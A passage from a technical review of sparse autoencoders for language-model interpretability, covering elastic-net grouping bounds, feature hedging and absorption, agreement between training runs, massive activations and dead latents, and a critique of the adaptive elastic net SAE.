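Their results also limit how much this matters. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to offset the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. If a probe relies mainly on stable latents, the latents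 it uses are thus more likely to have counterparts in another run, but its coefficients still depend on which other latents the run produced.

### Scale

The penalty also needs a fixed scale. Multiplying a feature's activations by s > 1 and dividing its coefficient by s leaves the prediction unchanged but shrinks the penalty. At λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5, a coefficient of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48. With activations ten times as large, the coefficient is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.019. If training can change both the features and the readout (the linear model that predicts from them), it can make the penalty arbitrarily small.

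The grouping bound then becomes useless. For two columns of length s, the bound is (|y|/λ₂) · s√(2(1 − ρ)), which grows with s while the coefficients shrink. At s = 10, ρ = 0.95 and |y| = 1, the bound is 6.3, while the coefficients are about 0.08.

Standardising the columns prevents this in the usual workflow, where the researcher trains the SAE first and the probe afterwards. Joint training needs another safeguard. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) trains a dictionary D together with a readout that has a squared penalty. The features are the codes h, the coefficients that represent each input as a combination of atoms. Limiting each atom to length 1 stops the atoms from growing while the codes shrink, and a lasso penalty λ₁|h|₁ stops the codes from growing while the atoms shrink. With a squared error of ½|a − Dh|² for an input a, setting every code to zero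 gives a loss of ½|a|², so the absolute values of the optimal codes cannot sum to more than |a|²/(2λ₁). For inputs of length 1 and λ₁ = 0.15, a typical value in the paper's experiments, the limit is 3.3.

If the scale is controlled and the readout is optimal for the final features, a version of the theorem still holds at the end of joint training. But training may have made those features similar or different because doing so lowered the total loss. The guarantee is then conditional on columns that depend partly on the label and the penalty.

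### Sample

New prompts change the correlations between features, and therefore how the features are grouped. Suppose a broader set of prompts lowers the correlation in the idle-feature example from 0.95 to 0.3. At λ₂ = 0.5 and λ₁ = 0, the coefficients become 0.653 for the other feature and 0.069 for the idle one, so the idle feature's share falls from 44% to 10%. The bound on the gap between the coefficients rises from 0.63 to 2.37.

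When latents fire rarely, a single text can greatly change the correlation between them. Suppose two latents each fire on two of 2,000 texts, always with the same strength. Their correlation is about 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether they share none, one or both of those texts. At the average firing rates that Gerasimov and colleagues report, a latent would be active in only about four to nine rows of a 2,000-row design matrix with one token per row. The theorem holds for whatever correlation the sample contains, but that correlation may be a poor guide to the correlation in other texts.

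The description of a column can also change with the sample. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on sentence representations from BERT. Readers described what the sentences that most activated a given coordinate had in common. For one coordinate, three collections of text led to three confident but incompatible descriptions. Readers also found patterns in 82% of cases for random directions and 80% for the model's own coordinates, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. A researcher who finds two latents with similar coefficients and similar descriptions should therefore check both on a second set of texts.

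### A grouping bound for the latent activations

In sparse coding, the dictionary itself is the design matrix, so coherence takes the place of activation correlation. For one token with activation vector a, consider the criterion

½|a − Dh|² + λ₁|h|₁ + λ₂|h|²,

where the atoms have length 1 and the codes h cannot be negative. Let dᵢ and dⱼ be two atoms with coherence c. The proof of the grouping theorem carries over, with atoms in place of columns and the activation vector in place of the response. For two positive codes, subtracting the stationarity conditions gives hᵢ − hⱼ = (dᵢ − dⱼ)ᵀr/(2λ₂), where r = a − Dh is the reconstruction error. The remaining steps are the same as before and lead to

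|hᵢ − hⱼ| ≤ |a| · √(2(1 − c))/(2λ₂).

As in a probe, the bound also holds if one coefficient is zero. The factor 2 in the denominator comes from the ½ in front of the squared error. Mairal and colleagues write the squared penalty as (λ₂/2)|h|², so their denominator is λ₂.

Grouping has a different effect here than in a probe. Suppose a token's activation vector is exactly d₁, and a second atom has a coherence of 0.95 with it. At λ₂ = 0.25 and λ₁ = 0, the codes are 0.443 and 0.353, as in the idle-feature example. The second latent fires about 80% as strongly as the first, even though the token's only connection to the second concept is the overlap between the two atoms. If this happens on many tokens, the two latents will have highly correlated columns in any later probe.

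In practice the squared penalty is much weaker. Chaudhry and colleagues add this penalty to an SAE with a separate lasso weight for each latent, and use λ₂ = 0.0001 on activations of length 1. Even if the lasso weights were equal, the bound at a coherence of 0.95 would be 1,581, while the criterion already limits every code to at most 71.

### Two conditions that SAEs break

The bound assumes that the dictionary is fixed and that the codes exactly minimise the criterion. SAE training changes the dictionary, and the encoder only approximates those codes.

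When the dictionary can change, the squared penalty favours duplicate atoms. Take an activation vector of length 1 that points along one atom, with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.25. With a single atom, the best code is 0.6 and the criterion is 0.23. With four identical atoms, each code is 0.2, they sum to 0.8, and the criterion falls to 0.14. The four codes are exactly equal, as the bound requires at a coherence of 1, but we can't learn anything about the language model from this equality because the penalty itself favoured the duplication. A real SAE has a limited number of atoms, so each copy takes the place of an atom that could represent something else.

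The second condition fails because the encoder computes its codes in one pass. Each latent has its own encoder weights, so two latents with the same atom can have different activations. For example, their values before the ReLU might be 1 and −0.5, giving activations of 1 and 0. The bound for exact codes would require these activations to be equal. Training lowers the criterion on average, but this does not guarantee that the codes satisfy the stationarity conditions on any particular token. A TopK SAE without a squared penalty also has no λ₂ to put into the bound.

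After training, a researcher could restore both conditions by freezing the dictionary and computing the exact codes with an optimisation algorithm. The bound would then hold for every pair of atoms, but it would apply to these new codes and not to the activations that the SAE's own encoder produces.

### What theory can prove about learned dictionaries

Researchers studied elastic-net sparse coding with learned dictionaries long before SAEs, and their results show which guarantees remain when the dictionary is learned. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) presents an algorithm that repeatedly computes the exact codes of a new data point under the current dictionary, then updates the dictionary to fit all the codes so far. Each step is a convex problem, but finding the dictionary and the codes jointly is not.

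Mairal and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to stationary points of the objective, where small changes to the dictionary bring no first-order improvement. No algorithm known at the time, including theirs, was guaranteed to find the global optimum, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. The proof also assumes that each data point has a unique code. This assumption can fail when atoms are nearly parallel, which matters in practice because they observed that the atoms of learned dictionaries are generally highly correlated. Adding a squared penalty makes the code unique.

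The 2010 paper *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* relies on a stability result that also requires λ₂ to be positive. For bounded data, the exact codes change by at most a constant multiple of any change in the input or the dictionary (Lipschitz continuity). This makes it possible to train the dictionary on a prediction task by gradient descent, even though the codes have kinks where they reach zero. Mairal and colleagues still set λ₂ = 0 without trouble in most of their experiments. The exception was reconstructing image patches from a few measurements, where λ₂ = 0 made training unstable and kept it from converging.

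A grouping bound follows directly from this stability. If two atoms dᵢ and dⱼ trade places in the dictionary, their codes trade places too. The change in the dictionary has size √2|dᵢ − dⱼ|, and the change in the codes has size √2|hᵢ − hⱼ|. Lipschitz continuity therefore gives

|hᵢ − hⱼ| ≤ L|dᵢ − dⱼ| = L√(2(1 − c)).

Nearly identical atoms thus have nearly equal codes for the same reason that a small training step changes the codes only slightly. The result helps little in comparing training runs with different random seeds, because their dictionaries may be far apart.

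Stable codes also help to prove that a readout will work on new data. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding (2012)* derives generalisation bounds for linear predictors trained together with a dictionary. The proof depends on the codes being stable under small changes to the dictionary, whereas for a dictionary trained only to reconstruct its inputs, a stable reconstruction error is enough. The bounds concern prediction accuracy, and two dictionaries can predict equally well while dividing the credit among different atoms.

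Recovering the true atoms requires further assumptions. Shi and colleagues' review of such results cites an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the optimal SAE recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. Chen and colleagues proved recovery for one SAE variant, but under an assumed model of how the features generate the activations. Neither good reconstruction nor easily described latents establish that a language model's activations meet these assumptions.

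## How sparse autoencoders merge, mix and drop correlated features

When two concepts often occur together, SAE training may produce one latent that responds to both, or a latent for the general concept that fails to activate on some of its instances. The columns of the design matrix are then correlated differently from the concepts, even before a researcher fits a probe.

Researchers study these failures mainly on synthetic data, where they know the right answer. They choose one direction for each concept, decide how often each concept is active, and add up the active directions to form each input. After training an SAE on these inputs, they compare its latents with the true concepts.

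### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with fewer latents than concepts. These SAEs mixed correlated concepts into their latents, which the researchers call feature hedging. Their simplest example uses an SAE with one latent and two concepts, A and B, whose directions are at right angles. A is active on 25% of inputs. B is active on 20% of the inputs that contain A and never occurs without A. The trained latent pointed mainly along A but also included B at about a quarter of A's weight.

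A short calculation, which leaves out the bias terms, explains this result. Let the latent's direction be cos θ along A and sin θ along B. The squared reconstruction error is sin²θ on an input with only A and 1 − sin 2θ on an input with both. The expected error is therefore

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

If the latent represents A alone (θ = 0), the error is 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when θ = 13.3° and B has 0.24 times the weight of A. This mixture reconstructs the common inputs that contain only A slightly worse, but the rarer inputs that contain both much better.

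Chanin and colleagues then made B active on 20% of inputs with A and 10% of inputs without A, so the correlation between the two concepts was only 0.13. The latent still mixed in some of B with a lasso penalty of 0.001 on the activations, but it represented A alone with a penalty of 0.1. A latent that contains B also fires on inputs with only B, and a strong penalty on these extra activations raises the loss enough to prevent the mixing.

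A strong penalty does not help when B never occurs without A, because the mixture then causes no extra firing. It also fails when B is less likely with A (10%) than without it (20%), and the latent then acquires a negative amount of B. Adding a second latent solved the problem for both positively and negatively correlated concepts, even at the low penalty of 0.001.

The true concepts in real language models are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts that the new latents represent, the old atoms should change along the directions of the new ones. They measured this change and subtracted the change along 64 random directions. The difference was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer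 than for wider ones, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents.

In one example, a newly added latent responded to style sheets in web page code. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute found in links to style sheets. The evidence for wide SAEs is weaker, because random directions are a lenient baseline. Further training may change all atoms more along the directions of learned atoms than along random ones, whether or not hedging occurs.

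### Feature absorption

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens a different problem, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named feature absorption. It arises when one concept implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". In the paper's synthetic example, the SAE had four latents for four concepts. Concept A was active on 25% of inputs, and concept B was active on 5%, only ever together with A.

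A correct SAE would use two latents, each with activation 1, on an input that contains both concepts. The trained SAE used only one. Its latent for B had an atom that pointed along A + B, and its latent for A switched off whenever B was present. The reconstruction was still perfect, but the total activation was √2 (about 1.41) instead of 2, which lowered the lasso penalty.

Absorption changes both kinds of similarity between the two features. The activation correlation is 0.40 for the concepts but −0.11 for the latents, which never fire together. The concepts' directions are at right angles, but the atoms have a coherence of 0.71.

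Chanin and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent that responded to forms of "short" fired instead. Its atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe direction for initial S, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe direction from its atom, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

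"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates.

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | reconstruction error | sparsity |
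| Relation between the concepts | any correlation | one implies the other |
| Latents | one of the concepts has none of its own | both concepts have one |
| Encoder and decoder | mixed in the same way | mixed differently |
| Worse in | narrow SAEs | wide SAEs |

Matryoshka SAEs counteract absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then progressively larger sets, up to the full dictionary. If a "dog" latent in the first set is inactive on golden retrievers, that set's reconstruction gets worse. But each small set is in effect a narrow SAE, so hedging increases. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of the smaller sets in the training loss so that absorption and hedging partly cancelled. This improved several benchmark scores on Gemma-2-2b. However, in a synthetic example with three specific concepts that occurred at different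 frequencies, no single weight balanced the two errors for all three.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few of them can be active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this using an SAE with five latents and data with five concepts, two of which were active on average. One concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. When the SAE could use an average of two latents per input, it recovered all five concepts. When they lowered this limit to 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each acquired a positive amount of the correlated one. At the same lower limit, they acquired a negative amount when the correlation was −0.4, and there was no mixing when the concepts were uncorrelated.

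Reconstruction error is again the cause. In a larger example with 50 concepts, 11 were active on average, but the SAE could use only five latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88 under the same limit. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity would therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

Their proof includes a worked example with two concepts, A and B, and a limit of one active latent per input. A is active alone on 40% of inputs, both concepts are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Separate latents for A and B give an expected error of 0.4. Replacing the latent for A with a mixture of A and B in the ratio 3:2 lowers the error to 0.154. Using one latent for A and another for A + B reduces it to zero. This is the same pattern as absorption, so a tight limit on active latents can produce absorption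 without a lasso penalty.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare mixing with Zou and Hastie's grouping effect, which they mistakenly attribute to the lasso penalty instead of the squared penalty. They note that mixing, unlike grouping, occurs even at low correlations. Mixing also changes the columns themselves, whereas grouping only brings their coefficients closer together.

For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, sparse probes worked best when about 200 latents were active per token. Most public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked use fewer than 100. They propose the average absolute cosine between atoms as a diagnostic, since it rises when many atoms contain the same concept. This average was lowest at the correct number of active latents in the synthetic data, but it was nearly flat over a wide range on Gemma-2-2b. It is therefore more useful for detecting that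 the number of active latents is clearly too low than for finding the right number.

### Agreement between training runs

Researchers don't have access to the true concepts, so they often check whether SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same latents. The results depend on the definition of a match. Paulo and Belrose counted two latents as a match only if they were paired both when comparing encoder weights and when comparing decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents. Across nine such SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of these had descriptions that predicted their activations well, so a good description does not imply that a latent will recur with another seed.

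Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder atoms. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) requires agreement in both the encoder and decoder weights, and excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi and colleagues concluded in their survey that reproducibility depends on the training objective, the initialisation and the level of comparison, such as single latents or whole subspaces.

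Within one study, the type of SAE makes a large difference. The next table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. A stable latent has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and an unstable one in at most 5%. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
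|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with lasso penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The lasso penalty gave the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. Among the TopK SAEs, agreement was highest with 32 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that 32 might be too few for this layer. If so, the most reproducible TopK dictionary could also mix concepts the most.

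When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable between runs, even though automatically generated descriptions could still score well. High agreement between runs is therefore evidence that the SAE has found structure the language model learned in training. But separate runs can make the same mistake. In the example with one latent and two concepts, the error has a single minimum, so every successful run will learn the same mixture of A and B.

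### One dominant direction

Much of the disagreement about which latents are most influential can come from massive activations, which are extremely large values that language models often produce in a few coordinates on a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along the first principal component.

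They trained TopK SAEs with different seeds and ranked the latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, only 4% to 13% of the top 50 latents had a match in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounted for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match.

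Delisle and Tan's explanation is that a TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations. It can therefore reconstruct a dominant direction v in many ways. Suppose the input is a·v, with a positive. One atom along v with activation a reconstructs it exactly. So do two atoms

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

each with activation a/(2 cos θ), where u is any direction at right angles to v. The parts along u cancel. At θ = 60°, both activations equal a. Another run may use a different direction, u′, at right angles to both u and v. Its atoms then have a cosine of only 0.25 with the atoms of the first run, so none of them count as a match.

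The cancellation also makes these latents look more important than they are. At θ = 60°, removing either one causes a squared error of a², as much as removing both. When only one is removed, three quarters of the error lies along u, which was not part of the input. In several models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution perpendicular to v. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent.

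A penalty β|h|₁ on the activations favours the single atom, because the total activation is a for one atom and a/cos θ for two. This is the lasso penalty, so the grouping effect does not cause this result. The table shows what happened when Delisle and Tan added the penalty to TopK training. The last column gives the share of variance outside the dominant direction that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

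| Model | β | Top 50 with a match | All latents with a match | Active latents | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.5 | 13.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 10% | 62.5% | 64.0 | 22.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 98% | 79.4% | 62.3 | 23.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 98% | 92.8% | 8.4 | 53.5% |

In GPT-2, the penalty raised agreement between runs on the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9% and hardly changed the reconstruction, but over 40% of all latents still had no match. The penalty also did not separate the dominant direction from the other latents. The number of latents partly aligned with that direction (squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.3) rose from about 65 to 1,307 per SAE. These latents still made up 73% of the top 50, though most of them now recurred in other runs. In Pythia-1.4B, agreement stayed at 98% under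 the strongest penalty, but the unexplained variance more than doubled. Runs can therefore agree closely even when their latents mix directions or their dictionaries miss much of the input.

A more direct remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. This raised agreement on the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, and it reduced the reconstruction error outside that direction in every model tested. But the accuracy of probes on 20 latents, averaged over four classification tasks, changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

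Researchers with an existing SAE can leave the partly aligned latents out of the ranking instead. Delisle and Tan tested this by changing latents to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2 and to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B. The evidence that the correction led to more useful latents comes from this intervention, not from the higher agreement.

### Probes fitted to mixtures

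In a probe on any of these latents, grouping depends on correlations between the SAE's latents, not between the model's concepts. For example, absorption would turn the earlier pair of latents, one for all dogs and one for golden retrievers, into one for other dogs and one for golden retrievers. The squared penalty would then no longer pull the two coefficients together. Ablation has a similar problem. The golden retriever latent's atom now also contains the direction for "dog", so zeroing that latent removes both directions.

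Hedging can shift credit to the wrong concept. In the example with one latent, suppose a behaviour depends only on B. A pure latent for A would correlate with the behaviour at 0.40, because B occurs only with A. The hedged latent correlates at 0.49, so a researcher who has labelled it "A" would overestimate how closely A is related to the behaviour.

Mixing can also create correlations between latents for unrelated concepts. For example, two uncorrelated concepts might each have a correlation of 0.4 with a third. If both latents also contain the third concept with a weight of 0.3, their activations have a correlation of about 0.25, ignoring any firing threshold. The two atoms that reconstruct a dominant direction are a more extreme case, because their activations are identical. An elastic-net probe would give them exactly equal coefficients, but this would only reflect how one training run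 happened to divide a single direction.

A second SAE with a different seed would probably expose that last case, but it may repeat the same hedging or absorption. Texts labelled by concept allow a more direct check. For nested concepts, a researcher can compare the general latent's activation on texts with only A and on texts with both A and B. In the examples above, a pure latent for A has an activation of 1 on both. The hedged latent has 0.97 on texts with only A and 1.20 on texts with both concepts, while the absorbed latent has 1 and 0, respectively.

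## Sparse autoencoders trained with an elastic-net penalty

An SAE can also be trained with an elastic-net penalty on its latents' activations. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this most directly. They mainly wanted to reduce the number of dead latents, which never fire and so waste part of the dictionary. They also report that their method spreads activation over groups of correlated latents, which would be a grouping effect in a learned dictionary.

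### Unstable codes and dead latents

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to coherent dictionaries. When atoms are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the ideal lasso code.

Suppose two atoms have a coherence of 0.99, the lasso penalty λ₁ is 0.1, and the squared error is multiplied by ½, as in their loss. An activation vector of length 1 halfway between the atoms gives both latents an activation of 0.45. Shifting the vector by 0.064 towards one atom changes the latent activations to 0.90 and 0, so they move ten times as far as the input. For two active atoms with coherence c, this factor is at most 1/√(1 − c).

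An SAE's encoder computes each activation by applying a ReLU to one weighted sum, so it needs very large weights to follow such steep changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps the weights too small for this, and that training instead pushes the affected latents' weighted sums below zero. The ReLU has a slope of zero there, so these latents receive no further training signal and stay dead.

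### A loss with adaptive weights

Their remedy is the adaptive elastic net SAE, or AEN-SAE. Without the bias term, its loss for an activation vector a is

½|a − Dh|² + λ₁ Σ wᵢ|hᵢ| + λ₂|h|².

The weights wᵢ adapt an idea from the adaptive lasso, which penalises large coefficients less than small ones. During training, the method keeps a running average mᵢ of each latent's activation. It also computes a reference value, m_ref, the mean of the running averages of the most active latents (the top 5% in the Llama experiment). The weight is

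wᵢ = (m_ref/mᵢ)^γ,

limited to values between 0.01 and 10. With γ = 0.5, a latent with a quarter of the reference activity gets a weight of 2, and one with a hundredth gets 10. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4,000 training steps, because a useful latent that starts badly could otherwise get a heavy penalty before it has learned anything.

The formula penalises active latents less than inactive ones. But Chaudhry and colleagues attribute their method's more even use of latents to a larger penalty on highly active latents, which stops them from dominating. Their explanation contradicts the formula, so the weights as defined cannot work that way.

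The weights are also meant to prevent the lasso's shrinkage, but at least 95% of latents have a weight of about 1 or more, because a latent outside the top 5% cannot be more active than the average of the top 5%. The penalty on these latents is about the same as an ordinary lasso penalty with the same λ₁, or larger. On Pythia-70M with about 128 active latents, the AEN-SAE's reconstructions had 88% of the original activations' total magnitude, compared with 95% for a TopK SAE.

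### What the stability theorem guarantees

The squared penalty is the basis of a stability theorem. For a fixed dictionary and fixed weights, let h(a) be the exact minimiser of the loss over non-negative codes. Then for any two inputs a and a′,

|h(a) − h(a′)| ≤ |a − a′| / (2√(2λ₂)).

The proof has three steps, with Δa and Δh for the differences between the two inputs and between their codes.

1. Write down the optimality conditions for both codes, subtract one from the other, and take the inner product with Δh.
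2. The lasso term contributes a non-negative amount because it is convex. Dropping it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |DΔh|² + 2λ₂|Δh|² ≤ |Δa| · |DΔh|.
3. For any number u, |Δa|u − u² is at most |Δa|²/4. Setting u = |DΔh| gives 2λ₂|Δh|² ≤ |Δa|²/4, which is the theorem.

At λ₂ = 0.0001, the value in the Llama experiment, the theorem's constant is 35.4. In the example with a coherence of 0.99, the lasso code moves at most ten times as far as the input, and the squared penalty lowers this factor only to 9.8. Halving the factor would take a λ₂ fifty times as large. For a pair of atoms, the theorem gives a tighter bound than the lasso's only if their coherence exceeds 0.9992. The penalty can matter more when many atoms are active together, because a large set can be close to linearly dependent even if no two atoms in it are nearly parallel.

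Another theorem shows that, under its assumptions, the AEN-SAE eventually identifies every useful latent, meaning every latent with a nonzero average activation in an ideal code. It does not need the irrepresentable condition that the lasso needs. One assumption is that the running averages converge to the averages of that ideal code, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Another is that the penalty on useless latents grows without limit. The weights are capped at 10, so Chaudhry and colleagues state a practical version that requires λ₁ times the largest weight to be much greater than 1. In their search on Pythia, λ₁ was at most 0.01, so this product was at most 0.1.

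Both theorems describe exact codes for a given dictionary, which an SAE's encoder only approximates. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Beyond SAEs*. They trained a ReLU SAE with a lasso penalty on synthetic data with 3,072 known atoms. The SAE recovered the atoms almost perfectly, but its activations had an average correlation of 0.833 with the true ones. When they kept the same dictionary and optimised the code for each input separately, the correlation rose to 0.975.

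### Results against TopK

Chaudhry and colleagues compared the AEN-SAE with TopK SAEs in three settings:

- Synthetic data with 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions. Each atom is a mixture of its own random direction and one direction that all atoms share, and a parameter ρ sets their typical coherence. Each input combines 16 randomly chosen atoms in amounts between 1 and 3.
- Activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents, about 205 million training tokens and three random seeds.
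- Activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and about 400 million training tokens.

| Data | Active latents | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ρ = 0.9 | about 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Synthetic, ρ = 0.9 | about 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-70M | about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
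| Pythia-70M | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M | about 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The AEN-SAE had fewer dead latents than TopK in every setting except Pythia with about 16 active latents, but it reconstructed both language models' activations less accurately. On Llama with about 32 active latents, it kept 3.7 times as many latents alive as TopK but explained well under half as much variance. Even with 126 active latents, it explained less variance than TopK did with 32.

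The plain elastic net, which uses the same weight for every latent, did poorly on Pythia. It kept more than 200 latents active, and the median condition number of the active atoms exceeded 10¹³. (The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between atoms, so a huge value means the atoms are almost linearly dependent.) The stability theorem also holds for the plain elastic net, so it cannot explain why the adaptive version did better.

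A simpler explanation is that the plain elastic net's lasso penalty was too weak. Chaudhry and colleagues searched values of λ₁ up to 0.05 for the lasso but only up to 0.01 for the elastic net. The AEN-SAE was also limited to 0.01, but its weights could multiply the penalty by up to ten. A plain elastic net with a larger λ₁ might also have produced sparse codes.

Some evidence suggests that the squared penalty matters. Without it, the AEN-SAE becomes an adaptive lasso, which collapsed to fewer than two active latents at most settings on the synthetic data with ρ = 0.9. It also collapsed often on Pythia. Neither theorem explains why such a small λ₂ would prevent the collapse.

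The TopK baseline was weaker than it could have been, because Chaudhry and colleagues left out the auxiliary loss usually used with this type of SAE. This loss trains dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents miss. They wanted to compare the methods with equal compute and no such additions, but a researcher choosing an SAE would normally include it. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, and with 64 active latents the auxiliary loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. Without the loss, the number of dead latents in those SAEs fell steadily as the number of active latents increased, whereas on Pythia the dead share rose from 2.3% to 13.9% between 16 and 32 active latents.

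### Another explanation for dead latents

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace dead latents to the average activation vector. If this vector is long, it adds a large constant to every latent's weighted sum. Latents whose encoder weights point away from it start out with negative sums on every input and never fire. In a TopK SAE, the latents that point most directly along it are among the k largest on almost every input, so most of the others never fire.

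Let R be the length of the average vector divided by the typical distance of an activation from it. For a randomly initialised SAE with n latents, Simon and colleagues derive these approximate dead shares:

- ReLU SAE: Φ(−C/R)
- TopK SAE: Φ(t − C/R)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k/n, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, R had a rank correlation with the initial share of dead latents of 0.82 for ReLU SAEs and 0.89 for TopK SAEs. Subtracting the average vector before training lowered this share from 83% to almost zero for the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues could train a TopK SAE without any dead latents for every language model they tested.

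This explanation fits the synthetic test well. At ρ = 0.9, every atom has a large positive component along the shared direction, so the average input has a length of about 30. Inputs typically lie about 3.4 from this average, which gives R ≈ 9. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, the formulas predict that 95% of latents are dead in a TopK SAE and 32% in a ReLU SAE. Chaudhry and colleagues found 97.7% for TopK and 40.9% for the AEN-SAE, which uses a ReLU.

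Part of this agreement could be due to chance, since the formulas describe an SAE before training. Raising ρ in this design increases both the coherence and the length of the average vector, so we cannot tell from this test which one causes the latents to die. Repeating it with the average subtracted from the inputs would separate the two. The test also provides little evidence about correlated concepts, because it draws the active atoms at random, which leaves their activations almost uncorrelated however coherent the atoms are.

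Choi and colleagues provide evidence that the encoder is not the only cause of dead atoms. They removed the encoder and computed each input's lasso code by iterative optimisation throughout training, but 9,767 of 12,288 atoms still died on Pythia-160M. When they recomputed the selected activations without the lasso penalty before each dictionary update, no atoms died and the reconstruction R² rose from 0.69 to 0.92. In this case, either the shrinkage or the stronger lasso penalty they needed without the recomputation seems to have caused the dead atoms.

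### Checking the grouping claim

Chaudhry and colleagues write that the AEN-SAE distributes activation across correlated groups of latents. The earlier bound for sparse codes, which assumes equal weights, does not guarantee this. At λ₂ = 0.0001 and |a| = 1, the bound allows the activations of two latents with coherence 0.99 to differ by up to 707, but the criterion already limits every activation to 71.

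In their experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues rescale each activation vector to a length equal to the square root of its dimension, which is 22.6 for Pythia and 64 for Llama. This raises the bound to about 16,000 for Pythia and 45,000 for Llama. The limit from the criterion rises in proportion, so the bound is still ten times too large to be useful. Even for vectors of length 1, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 would require a coherence within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

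Unequal weights weaken the guarantee further. If both latents are active, subtracting their optimality conditions gives

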